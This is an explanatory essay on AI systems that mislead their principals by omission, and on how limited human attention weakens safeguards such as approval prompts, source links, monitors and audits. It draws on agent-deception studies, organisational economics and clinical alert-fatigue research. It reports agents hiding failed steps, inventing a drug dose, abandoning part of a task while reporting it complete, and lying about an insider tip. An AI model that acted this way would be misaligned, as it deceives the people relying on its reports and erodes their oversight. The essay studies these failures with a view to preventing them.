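# Limited human attention and safeguards against selective reporting by AI systems

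## What is selective reporting, and why do its remedies cost attention?

Selective reporting means shaping someone's beliefs by choosing what to include, omit or stress, and in what order, without stating anything false. Employees have long done this to their managers, and researchers who study organisations have written about it for decades. AI systems now do a growing share of the reporting. They summarise contracts, inboxes and case files for people who act on the summaries without having read the originals.

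In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf another party acts. Here the principal is the person or body an AI system acts for and reports to, such as an executive, an official or an ordinary user. The system usually has information that the principal could observe only with some effort, and it might not pass that information on. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats this information gap as a basic property of delegating work to AI agents, meaning language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

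Suppose an executive has to decide by Friday whether to renew a contract with a supplier. An AI system goes through 400 pages of records and writes a one-page briefing. It reports that the supplier delivered 97% of its orders on time, that its prices fell by 4% over the year, and that it passed its quality audits in 2024 and 2025. All of this is true, but the records also show that the supplier failed a factory safety audit this spring. The briefing leaves that out, and the executive renews the contract.

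The failed audit is a material omission, meaning a fact left out of a report that would probably have changed the principal's decision. The definition includes the effect on the decision because a one-page briefing on 400 pages omits nearly everything, as the executive wants. Whether an omission is material depends on the decision, so leaving out the audit would not have been material for a colleague who only needed delivery dates.

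The definition of selective reporting doesn't depend on motive, because the executive is equally misinformed whether or not the omission was intentional. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' disregard for truth, uses the term paltering for technically true statements that mislead by omitting context, but only where the omission is intentional. Omissions can also have other causes. In Communications of the ACM's *The Reasons AI May Act Secretive*, Peter Swimm, a former principal program manager at Microsoft Copilot Studio, points to the rules that companies place between a model and its users, which can hold information back regardless of what the model would have produced.

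### Why an omission is harder to catch than a falsehood

The briefing omits the spring audit but makes no false claim that a reader could object to. To find the gap, the executive has to think of safety audits unprompted, work out where the firm keeps them, open the right file and judge whether it matters. Linking each sentence to its source would not shorten that search much, because every link would lead to a record that supports the sentence. A false claim that the supplier had passed every audit would have been easier to catch, since the executive could have checked it and anyone at the firm who knew about the spring audit might have objected on first reading.

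Researchers also need more evidence to label an omission than a false claim. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, ran agents through simulated everyday tasks in email, shopping and music apps, and had an automated auditor compare each report with the record of the run. The auditor can label a report a falsification if the record contradicts one of its claims, but to label it concealment, the auditor must establish that the agent already knew a material fact and that the report either implied completeness or should have disclosed that fact. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs and remove others. It made the additions, abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, marked the task complete and reported only the additions. Detecting this required comparing the report with the original request and the notice.

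Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked the automated judge in *DecepEval* against human annotators on 100 sampled cases. The two agreed on 97% of them, and the disagreements came mainly from implicit concealment. Xu and colleagues also suggest that selective disclosure is harder to detect in medical, legal and financial work, where a checker must reconstruct evidence across many steps, than in software, where a test either passes or fails. A supplier briefing looks much more like medical, legal or financial work than like software.

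### What AI agents have left out in tests

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, asked whether agents hide bad news from users as subordinates hide it from bosses. They gave 200 tasks to agents built on 11 language models, including GPT-5, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The user in these tasks sees only the final report. Guo and colleagues count upward deception whenever

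Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, R the final report, τ the full record of the run, and Φ equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. In words: someone who reads the report would conclude that the task succeeded, and someone who reads the record would conclude that it failed.

The triggers were ordinary problems: a file-reading tool returned an error, a document lacked the figure the user wanted, or a download failed. No user encouraged the agents to lie, and the researchers removed wording that explicitly pressured them. The agents could always have replied honestly, for example by saying "I could not open the file." GPT-5 judged the replies, which is a weakness because it was also one of the models tested.

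| What went wrong | What the rate counts | Average of 11 agents | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | Definite answer, failure not mentioned | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| File lacks the needed fact | Definite answer, gap not mentioned | 76.4% | 55.0% to 90.0% |
| Requested file unreadable, similar file nearby | Answer from the similar file, switch not mentioned | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90.0% |
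| No download tool | Failed download not reported | 72.0% | 30.0% to 97.5% |
| No download tool | Invented file saved in place of the real one | 22.3% | 5.0% to 42.5% |
| File does not exist online | Failed download not reported | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |
| File does not exist online | Invented file saved in place of the real one | 45.0% | 0% to 70.0% |

These rates mix fabrication with omission, and only omission is selective reporting. In one alarming fabrication, an agent running GPT-5 had to look up a patient's dose of a blood thinner in a physician's order. The order named no dose, and the agent noted in its log that it could not choose between 15mg and 20mg, yet it answered 20mg. The agent did leave something out, but its main fault was inventing an answer, and a nurse who opened the order would see at once that it gave no dose.

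The published rates for the download tasks give an upper limit on omission. Guo and colleagues count an invented file only in runs where the agent also hid the failed download, so subtracting the rate of invented files from the rate of hidden failures gives the share of runs in which the agent hid the failure without creating an undisclosed fake file. That share is about 50% when the agent had no download tool and about 16% when the file did not exist. The true rate of pure omission must be lower, because these runs also include reports that falsely claimed success, and the published rates do not separate those from reports that simply left out the download.

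The tasks with a similar file nearby are most like the supplier briefing. In one, a user asked for third-quarter GDP growth from a presentation marked "FINAL". The agent, again GPT-5, could not open it. It found a draft in the same folder, with a note in its text that the data awaited verification, and answered "4". That number was in the draft, but the user needed to know it came from there.

Even this case differs from the supplier's, because Guo and colleagues measured agents hiding trouble in their own work, whereas the briefing leaves out a fact about a third party. It seems likely that a system prone to one would sometimes do the other, but the rates they measured are not estimates of how often business briefings leave out a failed audit.

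Guo and colleagues explicitly told three of the models with high rates not to guess and to report anything unusual, which lowered the rate but did not eliminate it. It fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for Deepseek-v3.1-terminus, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5. Dropping the demand for a fixed answer format, such as a single word or number, also lowered the rate, by between 22.5 and 40 percentage points. This second result suggests that busy principals who ask for one-line answers to save time may lose the caveats they need.

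All 11 models are now old. Zhang and colleagues tested nine, most of them from 2026, under pressures such as a message from a superior or a corrupted file. Their auditor judged 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's. Of the 414 deceptive runs across all models that the auditor could assign to a type, 69 (one in six) were concealment and most of the rest were plain falsehoods. Xu and colleagues found far worse behaviour on different tasks. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 9.3% of their tool-use tasks under neutral conditions and 36.0% when the task added an inducement. In long multi-step tasks, the rates were 58.3% and 83.3%. The behaviour persists in newer models, but no single rate describes it, because the same model can do well on one test and poorly on another in the same month.

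Asking the system directly is an obvious remedy, but it can fail. In a simulated trading case in *When Agents Collude* (2026), an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, traded on an insider tip and left the tip out of its report to its manager. When the manager asked about prior knowledge, the agent replied that it had relied solely on public data. That lie is easier to disprove than the omission, but someone still has to check the record.

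### The remedies and their price

Developers, researchers and lawmakers have proposed many safeguards. The main ones, as they might apply to the supplier briefing, are these:

- Source links connect each statement to the record behind it.
- Confidence labels mark how sure the system is of each statement.
- Approval prompts make the system wait for the executive's consent before it acts, for instance before it sends the renewal.
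- Full logs keep every step the system took and every document it opened.
- Required contents oblige every supplier briefing to cover set items, such as failed audits. A firm can back them with a hard stop, a rule that blocks an action until a condition is met, whether or not anyone reads the warning.
- A second AI's review compares the briefing with the 400 pages.
- Opposed reports give the executive one case for renewal and another against it.
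- Audits put the reporting system, or a sample of its past briefings, before an outside examiner.
- Legal duties make the company that built or deployed the system answerable for material omissions.

Several of these safeguards do nothing until the executive looks. A safeguard's attention cost is the number of minutes a principal must personally spend on scrutiny for it to work. Firms already rely heavily on human scrutiny. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

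Simple arithmetic shows what happens as reports multiply:

share of reports checked = minutes available ÷ (number of reports × minutes per check)

If an executive has 30 minutes a day for checking reports and each check takes 6 minutes, the executive can check five a day. That is 25% of the reports if 20 arrive but only 2.5% if 200 arrive, and checking all 200 would take 20 hours. Both times are assumptions, and the time available differs between an executive, an official and a private user, but whatever the starting figures, the share checked falls in proportion as the number of reports rises.

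The share of reports checked is also only an upper limit on the share of omissions caught. If the executive picks reports at random, and a check finds a material omission in half of the reports that contain one, checking 25% of reports catches 12.5% of omissions and checking 2.5% catches 1.25%.

The time each check takes and the number of checks needed both depend on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. With 200 reports a day and 6 minutes per check, the first would need about 470 minutes of daily review and the second about 355, both far more than someone with half an hour could do.

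The safeguards differ in how the attention they require grows. A per-report check, such as opening the source links in each briefing, requires the principal to scrutinize every report, so it takes more attention as the number of reports increases.

In an exception check, the principal reads only the few reports that something else has flagged. If a filter flags 2% of 200 reports, the executive reads four and spends 24 minutes. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that oversight of continuously running agents has to work in roughly this way, with clear criteria for when an agent should stop and ask a person. If the number of reports grows tenfold and the filter still flags 2%, the reading time also grows tenfold. The executive also relies on the filter to detect a missing audit.

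In a per-system check, an auditor examines the reporting system, or a sample of its reports, on behalf of everyone who relies on it. Spending 100 hours on a system with 10,000 users works out to 36 seconds per user, and takes none of the executive's time. Someone still has to pay the auditor, and a sample may miss an important briefing.

### The claim under test

Loosening a binding constraint would improve the result, while loosening other limits would change little. The claim examined here is that the principal's attention, more than any lack of tools, is the binding constraint on safeguards against selective reporting.

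In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human capacity to verify, which is limited by people's time, has replaced intelligence as the binding constraint on growth across the whole economy. Their model is theoretical and includes no measurements of how people read reports. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than people can review. Alert fatigue and automation bias can make this worse. With alert fatigue, people respond less to warnings or approval requests as these become frequent and mostly harmless. With automation bias, people tend to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers already cope by skimming.

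Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) offer a rival diagnosis in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They agree that the volume of material overwhelms users, but they also argue that users have virtually none of the mechanisms they need to review it effectively. If they are right, better tools would help considerably. Skill may also matter, since the 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were often highly confident while missing silent defects in an agent's work.

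In the supplier case, if six minutes with the records nearly always turned up the failed audit, better tools could add little to each check, and the executive's time would be the limit. If the audit was in a file that the executive could not open, or would not recognise as important, another free hour would not help. Some tools are harder to classify. Software that cut the check from six minutes to one would let the executive cover 15% of 200 reports in the same half-hour, instead of 2.5%. Such a tool supports the claim that attention is the limit if it helps by saving time, but counts against it if it helps by revealing what no amount of reading would have found.

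## How much can executives, officials and ordinary users check?

The executive was assumed to have half an hour a day for checking reports, and a study by Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School suggests that this was generous. They measured how 27 chief executives of companies with average annual revenue of $13.1 billion spent their time. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How CEOs manage time*, each executive's assistant coded the executive's time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for three months.

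The executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average (Fortune, 2018). About 37 meetings a week took up 72% of that time, and most of their stretches of time alone lasted an hour or less (Associations Now, 2018). That leaves about 17.5 hours a week for email, phone calls, preparation, thinking and reading. Half an hour of checking on each of five days would take up one-seventh of that time. An executive who spent all 17.5 hours on six-minute checks could check 175 reports a week, fewer than the 200 a day in the busier version of the supplier example.

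Executives also learn things in meetings. BloombergQuint reported that they spent 55% of their meeting time, about 25 hours a week, with senior managers of their own companies and 1%, about 27 minutes, with suppliers. An executive might well hear about the failed factory audit from the head of operations before opening a file. But that depends on the head of operations knowing about the audit and thinking to mention it. If the senior managers prepare with the same kind of AI briefing, they may all have missed the same fact.

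These figures describe a small and unusual group of 27 people, all of whom had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives. The study began in 2006, as MGMA notes, so it reflects working habits from before AI briefings. The assistants recorded how the time was spent, not how carefully anyone read. The figures therefore set an upper limit on the time available for checking, and the real amount could be far lower.

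Ordinary users are harder to generalize about, because their use of AI ranges from an occasional question to most of a working day. Among heavy users, Anthropic reports that people using Claude Code, its tool for delegating programming work to an AI agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That time presumably includes writing instructions and waiting as well as checking the agent's work.

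Claude Code can also do a lot of work between one look by the user and the next. According to The Decoder, the median step it took without a person lasted about 45 seconds and stayed fairly stable, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Users can usually scroll back through 45 seconds of work, but after 45 minutes many will probably read only the closing summary. Only one step in a thousand runs that long, so most users rarely face this problem, but the summary replaces the most work in those steps.

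### How much there is to check

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes two automated systems that monitor them. The first screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. The second reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which people see about 50.

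At six minutes each, 50 flagged transcripts take a person five hours to read. Reading all 100,000 flagged each week would take 10,000 hours, the full working time of 250 people. Anthropic has in effect already given up on having people check most of what its agents do and relies on software to choose which cases people should review.

People at Anthropic increasingly depend on the agents' reports, although the 30,000 agents do not all report to one person and much of their work is never reported. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A model leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. A supervisor who gave only the first instruction sees less of the work as it happens than a researcher who directs each step, and so has to reconstruct it from the results.

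Few organisations run anything on this scale, but academic publishing has a similar problem. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a reviewing committee can read in a cycle. This is an opinion, not a measurement. He also argues that reviewers used to treat good writing and thorough description as signs of careful work, and that AI has made both easy to produce. This matters just as much for briefings. A busy manager could once send back the sloppy memo and trust the careful one, but if every briefing is well written, the manager has lost a quick way to decide which ones need a closer look.

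### What happened to review when output doubled

The best measurements of how checking changes as volume rises come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed, and gave them a year to do it. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

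The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers took up AI tools in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Early adopters were already much more productive than the rest, so comparing users with non-users would have overstated the tools' effect.

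Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues estimate that AI use itself increased output by a smaller factor, about 1.5, and they are more confident of the direction than of the size. Reviewers had to deal with all the pull requests, whatever caused the increase.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
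| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

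The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The percentages in the table are consistent with this. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, but the total volume tripled, so the number with a human comment rose by about two-thirds. The number of reviewers grew by half, so careful review grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers and much more slowly than the amount of work that needed it.

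A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say. Some of the evidence also points away from careless review. After the target was set, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, once the researchers adjusted for size, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion. People had less time for each piece of code in general, but they hadn't stopped looking at AI-written code in particular.

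He and colleagues found no sign that the thinner review did harm, either in the share of changes that developers later reversed or in the number of fixes that followed soon after AI-written changes. They point out that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, so they can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

This study is only indirect evidence about the supplier case. It covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and it tracks changes in review over time without a comparison group. Code is also easier to check than a briefing, as Xu and colleagues suggested, and the reviewer can look at the changed code itself. If skilled reviewers with the original in front of them cut back this much when the volume tripled, an executive with only a one-page summary seems unlikely to do better.

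### Why an uninformed principal approves

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A chief executive who signs whatever the divisions propose has formal authority but not real authority.

In the model, a principal and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. At the start, all the projects look alike to both, and some are so bad that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and a higher probability requires more effort.

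The subordinate then tells the principal about whichever of the projects he chooses. This step amounts to selective reporting: even if the principal can verify everything he tells her, he decides what she hears about. What happens next depends on who is informed:

- If the principal is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, whatever the subordinate proposes.
- If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes the project that is best for him. She approves it, because on average it is better for her than nothing and she has no way of finding a better one.
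- If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose the subordinate is usually well informed, with e = 0.9:

| | Principal usually informed (E = 0.9) | Principal rarely informed (E = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's own choice prevails | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Subordinate's choice prevails | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Nothing happens | 0.01 | 0.09 |

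The principal has the same right to refuse in both columns, but in the second column her subordinate makes eight times as many decisions as she does.

Aghion and Tirole then give the principal m subordinates instead of one, each with separate projects. Her effort now costs more the more she spends on all of them together, and she chooses E so that

(1 − αe)B = g′(mE)

B is the value to her of her best project, and α is the share of that value she can expect when the subordinate gets the project he prefers. The left side is what she gains from a slightly better chance of being informed about one subordinate's projects. The right side, g′(mE), is the burden of the extra effort, which rises with her total effort, mE.

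If e stays the same, adding subordinates doesn't change the left side, so the total mE can't change either, and the principal spreads the same attention over more people. A principal who reaches E = 0.9 with one subordinate falls to 0.3 with three and 0.1 with nine, and the probability that a subordinate's choice prevails rises from 0.09 to 0.63 and then to 0.81. With ninety subordinates it is 0.89. E falls in the same proportion as the share of reports checked, but here the principal chooses this freely and is not making a mistake.

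In Aghion and Tirole's model of firms with human staff, it is always best for the firm to let the principal take on somewhat more than she can supervise well, because subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect their proposals to go through. It isn't clear that this applies to AI systems. An employee may put in less effort if the boss keeps overruling him, but there is little reason to expect a language model to search 400 pages more thoroughly because the executive has stopped checking. If it doesn't, the executive loses control without getting a more thorough search.

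In the model, a subordinate may also have reason to leave out facts that would help the principal investigate for herself, because a better-informed principal will overrule him more often. He gains from helping her only if her preferred project would give him, on average, more than a fraction e of his own best outcome, or more than 90% when e = 0.9. So the subordinates who know the most may have the most reason to withhold such facts. An AI system has no career to protect, but it might leave out the same facts if its training rewarded reports that people approved.

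### When approving without checking makes sense

How much this hurts the principal depends mostly on α, which in a simple version of the model is the probability that she and the subordinate prefer the same project. When their preferences differ, his choice is worth nothing to her. Suppose again that e = 0.9, and subtract nothing for her effort. If α = 0.5, a drop in E from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts her expected benefit from 0.945B to 0.505B. If α = 0.95, the same drop cuts it only from about 0.99B to 0.87B. A principal whose interests are that close to the subordinate's loses little by approving nearly everything, and she may be able to use her time better elsewhere.

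Urgency pushes in the same direction. In another version, the principal receives a proposal and decides how long to investigate before going ahead, while each day of delay costs her a day of benefit. Ignoring interest, she should approve at once if

α / (1 − α) ≥ h × T

where h is the chance per day, at the outset, that she finds out what she needs to know, and T is the number of days for which the project would pay off. With h = 0.2 and a project that pays off for 10 days, she should approve without checking if α is at least two-thirds. If it pays off for 40 days, α has to be at least 0.89. A rushed approval of a small, short-lived decision can be perfectly sensible. A three-year supply contract is a different matter.

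Two of the model's assumptions make approval look safer than it may be. The first is that the subordinate's preferred project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. Suppose a good contract earns the firm B, and the executive and the AI system agree 95% of the time, but in the other 5% the approved contract costs the firm 20B. The expected value of approving is then 0.95B − 0.05 × 20B = −0.05B, so the executive would do better to sign nothing. Aghion and Tirole mention a case where one project would cause a loss. In that case, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that the proposed project is not the loss-making one, which protects her if she can verify the evidence.

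The second assumption is that the principal knows α. In practice, an executive has to estimate it from experience, which selective reporting distorts. If earlier briefings left out failed audits and nothing went wrong for a while, the executive would conclude that the system could be trusted and check less. Similarly, the software company's quality measures could have stayed stable because the AI-written code was good enough to approve quickly, or because its defects took more than a few weeks to show up.

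### Officials, and who can hire readers

Porter and Nohria's time records do not cover ministers or legislators, so the argument about officials depends more on the model. Aghion and Tirole treat it as common knowledge that a president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. They also say that company directors who wait for the annual report to get involved usually have to rubber-stamp it, because by then it is too late to investigate. A minister who receives a submission the evening before a decision is in much the same position.

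Many officials decide in groups. In the model, whether a committee is better informed than a single reader depends on how burdensome reading is for each member. In a committee of five, each member bears the full burden of their own reading but gets only a fifth of the benefit, and may hope that someone else will do it. If the burden rises steadily with each additional bit of effort, a single reader would be informed with probability 0.5, but each of the five would be informed with probability 0.07, and the chance that at least one of them knows the facts would be only 0.32. The committee does better than a single reader if every member can spare a small amount of time with almost no burden and has none beyond it. If each member then has a 0.1 chance of finding the facts, the chance that at least one of the five does is 0.41, provided they look independently.

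Legislatures also differ from boards because their members often want different things. Aghion and Tirole note that such conflict can give each member more reason to find out the facts than to rely on the others. An opposition member has a stronger motive to look for the failed audit in a government supplier's file than a director who likes the chief executive does.

Executives, officials and ordinary users differ most in whether they can get someone else to read for them. Checking 200 reports a day takes 20 hours, which is work for two and a half full-time staff. A large company can easily afford that, and so can many ministers' offices, though the executive or minister then depends on what the staff choose to pass on. Checking 2,000 reports a day would take 25 people, and the cost would start to offset whatever the AI system saved.

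An ordinary user who asks an AI system about a tenancy agreement can't hire anyone to check the answer. They have far fewer answers to check than an executive, and could in principle read the whole agreement. But they asked the system in order to avoid reading it, and if a proper check takes as long as reading the agreement, there was little point in asking. Ordinary users may therefore check very little even when they have the time, and unlike executives and officials, they usually have no colleague who would notice what the answer left out.

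## Do people use the warnings, approval prompts and source links they are given?

Anyone can read the proposed command in an approval prompt and say yes or no in a few seconds, so if any safeguard could work for a busy person, this one should.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people use approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

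The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic also tested the same commands in auto mode, where an AI classifier, rather than the user, reviews each action. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic published these totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures in the table were calculated from them by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
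|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added almost nothing to the automatic classifier. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. Testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, so those may have been harder for anyone to recognise.

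Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like alert fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster.

However, testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, when they had seen few prompts, so fatigue during the session can't explain why they caught so few at the start. Some may have arrived with a habit of clicking yes. Others may have read the command without seeing the danger, in which case more time would have helped very little.

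### What users do with prompts in their own work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove they are careless. Most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and even someone who read each one closely might approve nearly all of them. The experiment is more informative because the right answer was known.

When Claude proposes a plan, however, users reject it 39% of the time. A rejected plan wasn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may have preferred another approach. But people do stop and object when they can judge the question and care about the answer. They can usually tell whether a plan matches what they wanted, whereas they may not understand a line of shell code.

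Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents. Michael and Roesner found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated review they can't inspect.

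*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. Gaps in the user's review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the agent had been running with automatic approval, a risk users accept because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which must also be among the 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

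The 80 cases support the claim that limited attention is the problem, and the 31 support Mitchell and colleagues' competing explanation that people lack the means to review properly. A user who studied the setup prompt for ten minutes would still not know what was in the script. The two problems also make each other worse, because people have less reason to read prompts that tell them little.

Approving actions one at a time can also fail to stop an agent from doing something the user forbade, because each step may be permitted on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that a full log would show this only to reviewers willing to piece the events together.

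### How far the approval study can be trusted

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. People might read more carefully if their own database were at risk, but less if they had a deadline.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This difference agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model graded the harm.

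In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which has the same title as Anthropic's post, the software blogger Simon Willison (2026) readily accepted that people tire of confirming actions. He also noted that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its resistance to outside attacks. The human testers did badly regardless of how well the classifier works.

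The study's biggest limitation here is that the danger was a harmful command rather than a slanted report. The tester could read the command on the screen, whereas the supplier briefing leaves out the failed safety audit, which should make the omission harder to catch. But an executive may know far more about suppliers than a tester knows about an unfamiliar codebase. The 13.6% is therefore not an estimate of how many omissions executives would notice.

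### When doctors override alerts

Hospitals have used such warnings for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks it against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

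*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) looked at a year of records from a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. The software raised 7,098 interaction alerts on 92,272 drug orders, or about one for every 13 orders. Physicians overrode 6,551 of the alerts, about 92%.

The software prompted the physicians for a reason. They chose "will monitor as recommended" for 33% of the overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for 27%. For another 26%, they said the patient had already tolerated the combination. They gave no reason for 13%. If they answered honestly, many of these physicians took the alert into account and went ahead with precautions. But choosing a reason from a list takes one click, and the study didn't cover what happened to the patients afterwards.

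An override can also be correct because the alert was wrong. Pharmaceutical Press cites a study of an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months were clinically appropriate. A doctor there who heeded those 28 and overrode the other 354 would have made no mistakes, yet would have an override rate of 92.7%, almost the same as the one in Medina. A doctor who overrode 354 alerts at random, without reading any, would have the same rate but would override about 26 of the 28 appropriate ones on average, leaving the patients involved unprotected.

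To tell whether overrides are mistakes, researchers have to look at them individually. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies that did this, mostly by having pharmacists or physicians compare the overrides with published guidelines. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall, from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Alerts and hospitals vary so much that no single figure describes how often an override is a mistake.

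Five of the 23 studies examined harm to patients from inappropriate overrides, and all five found an increase. Even a fairly careful filter doesn't prevent inappropriate overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, and their clinicians accepted 40% of the rest. The study reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate and 158 inappropriate.

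### Telling habit from good judgement

A sensible reader gives an alert more attention when it is worth more. In a simple form, it is worth reading when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that reading it would prevent a harm, L is the size of that harm, and c is the cost of reading. A doctor who has seen hundreds of false alarms is right to estimate a low p for the next similar one. But if the doctor is judging each alert, the response should change when p or L changes. If the doctor is clicking from habit, it should stay much the same.

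Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) likewise argue, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, that similar override rates across different types of alert would point more strongly to fatigue. If doctors override only one type too often, they may have misjudged how serious the danger is. Cutting the number of alerts might then do little good, and stating the danger more clearly might do more.

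In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers received at a 1,306-bed hospital in Alabama in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

| Type of allergy alert | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Patient had received the drug before | 98.9% |
| No record that the patient had received it | 98.8% |
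| Recorded reaction not life-threatening | 98.9% |
| Recorded reaction potentially life-threatening | 98.5% |
| Recorded allergy to the same drug | 98.7% |
| Recorded allergy to another drug in the same class | 99.0% |

Most of these alerts were probably worth ignoring. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, often after someone recorded the allergy, and only 9.7% of alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. But the override rate barely fell when the patient had no record of receiving the drug, or when the recorded reaction could be fatal. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect such alerts and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the default.

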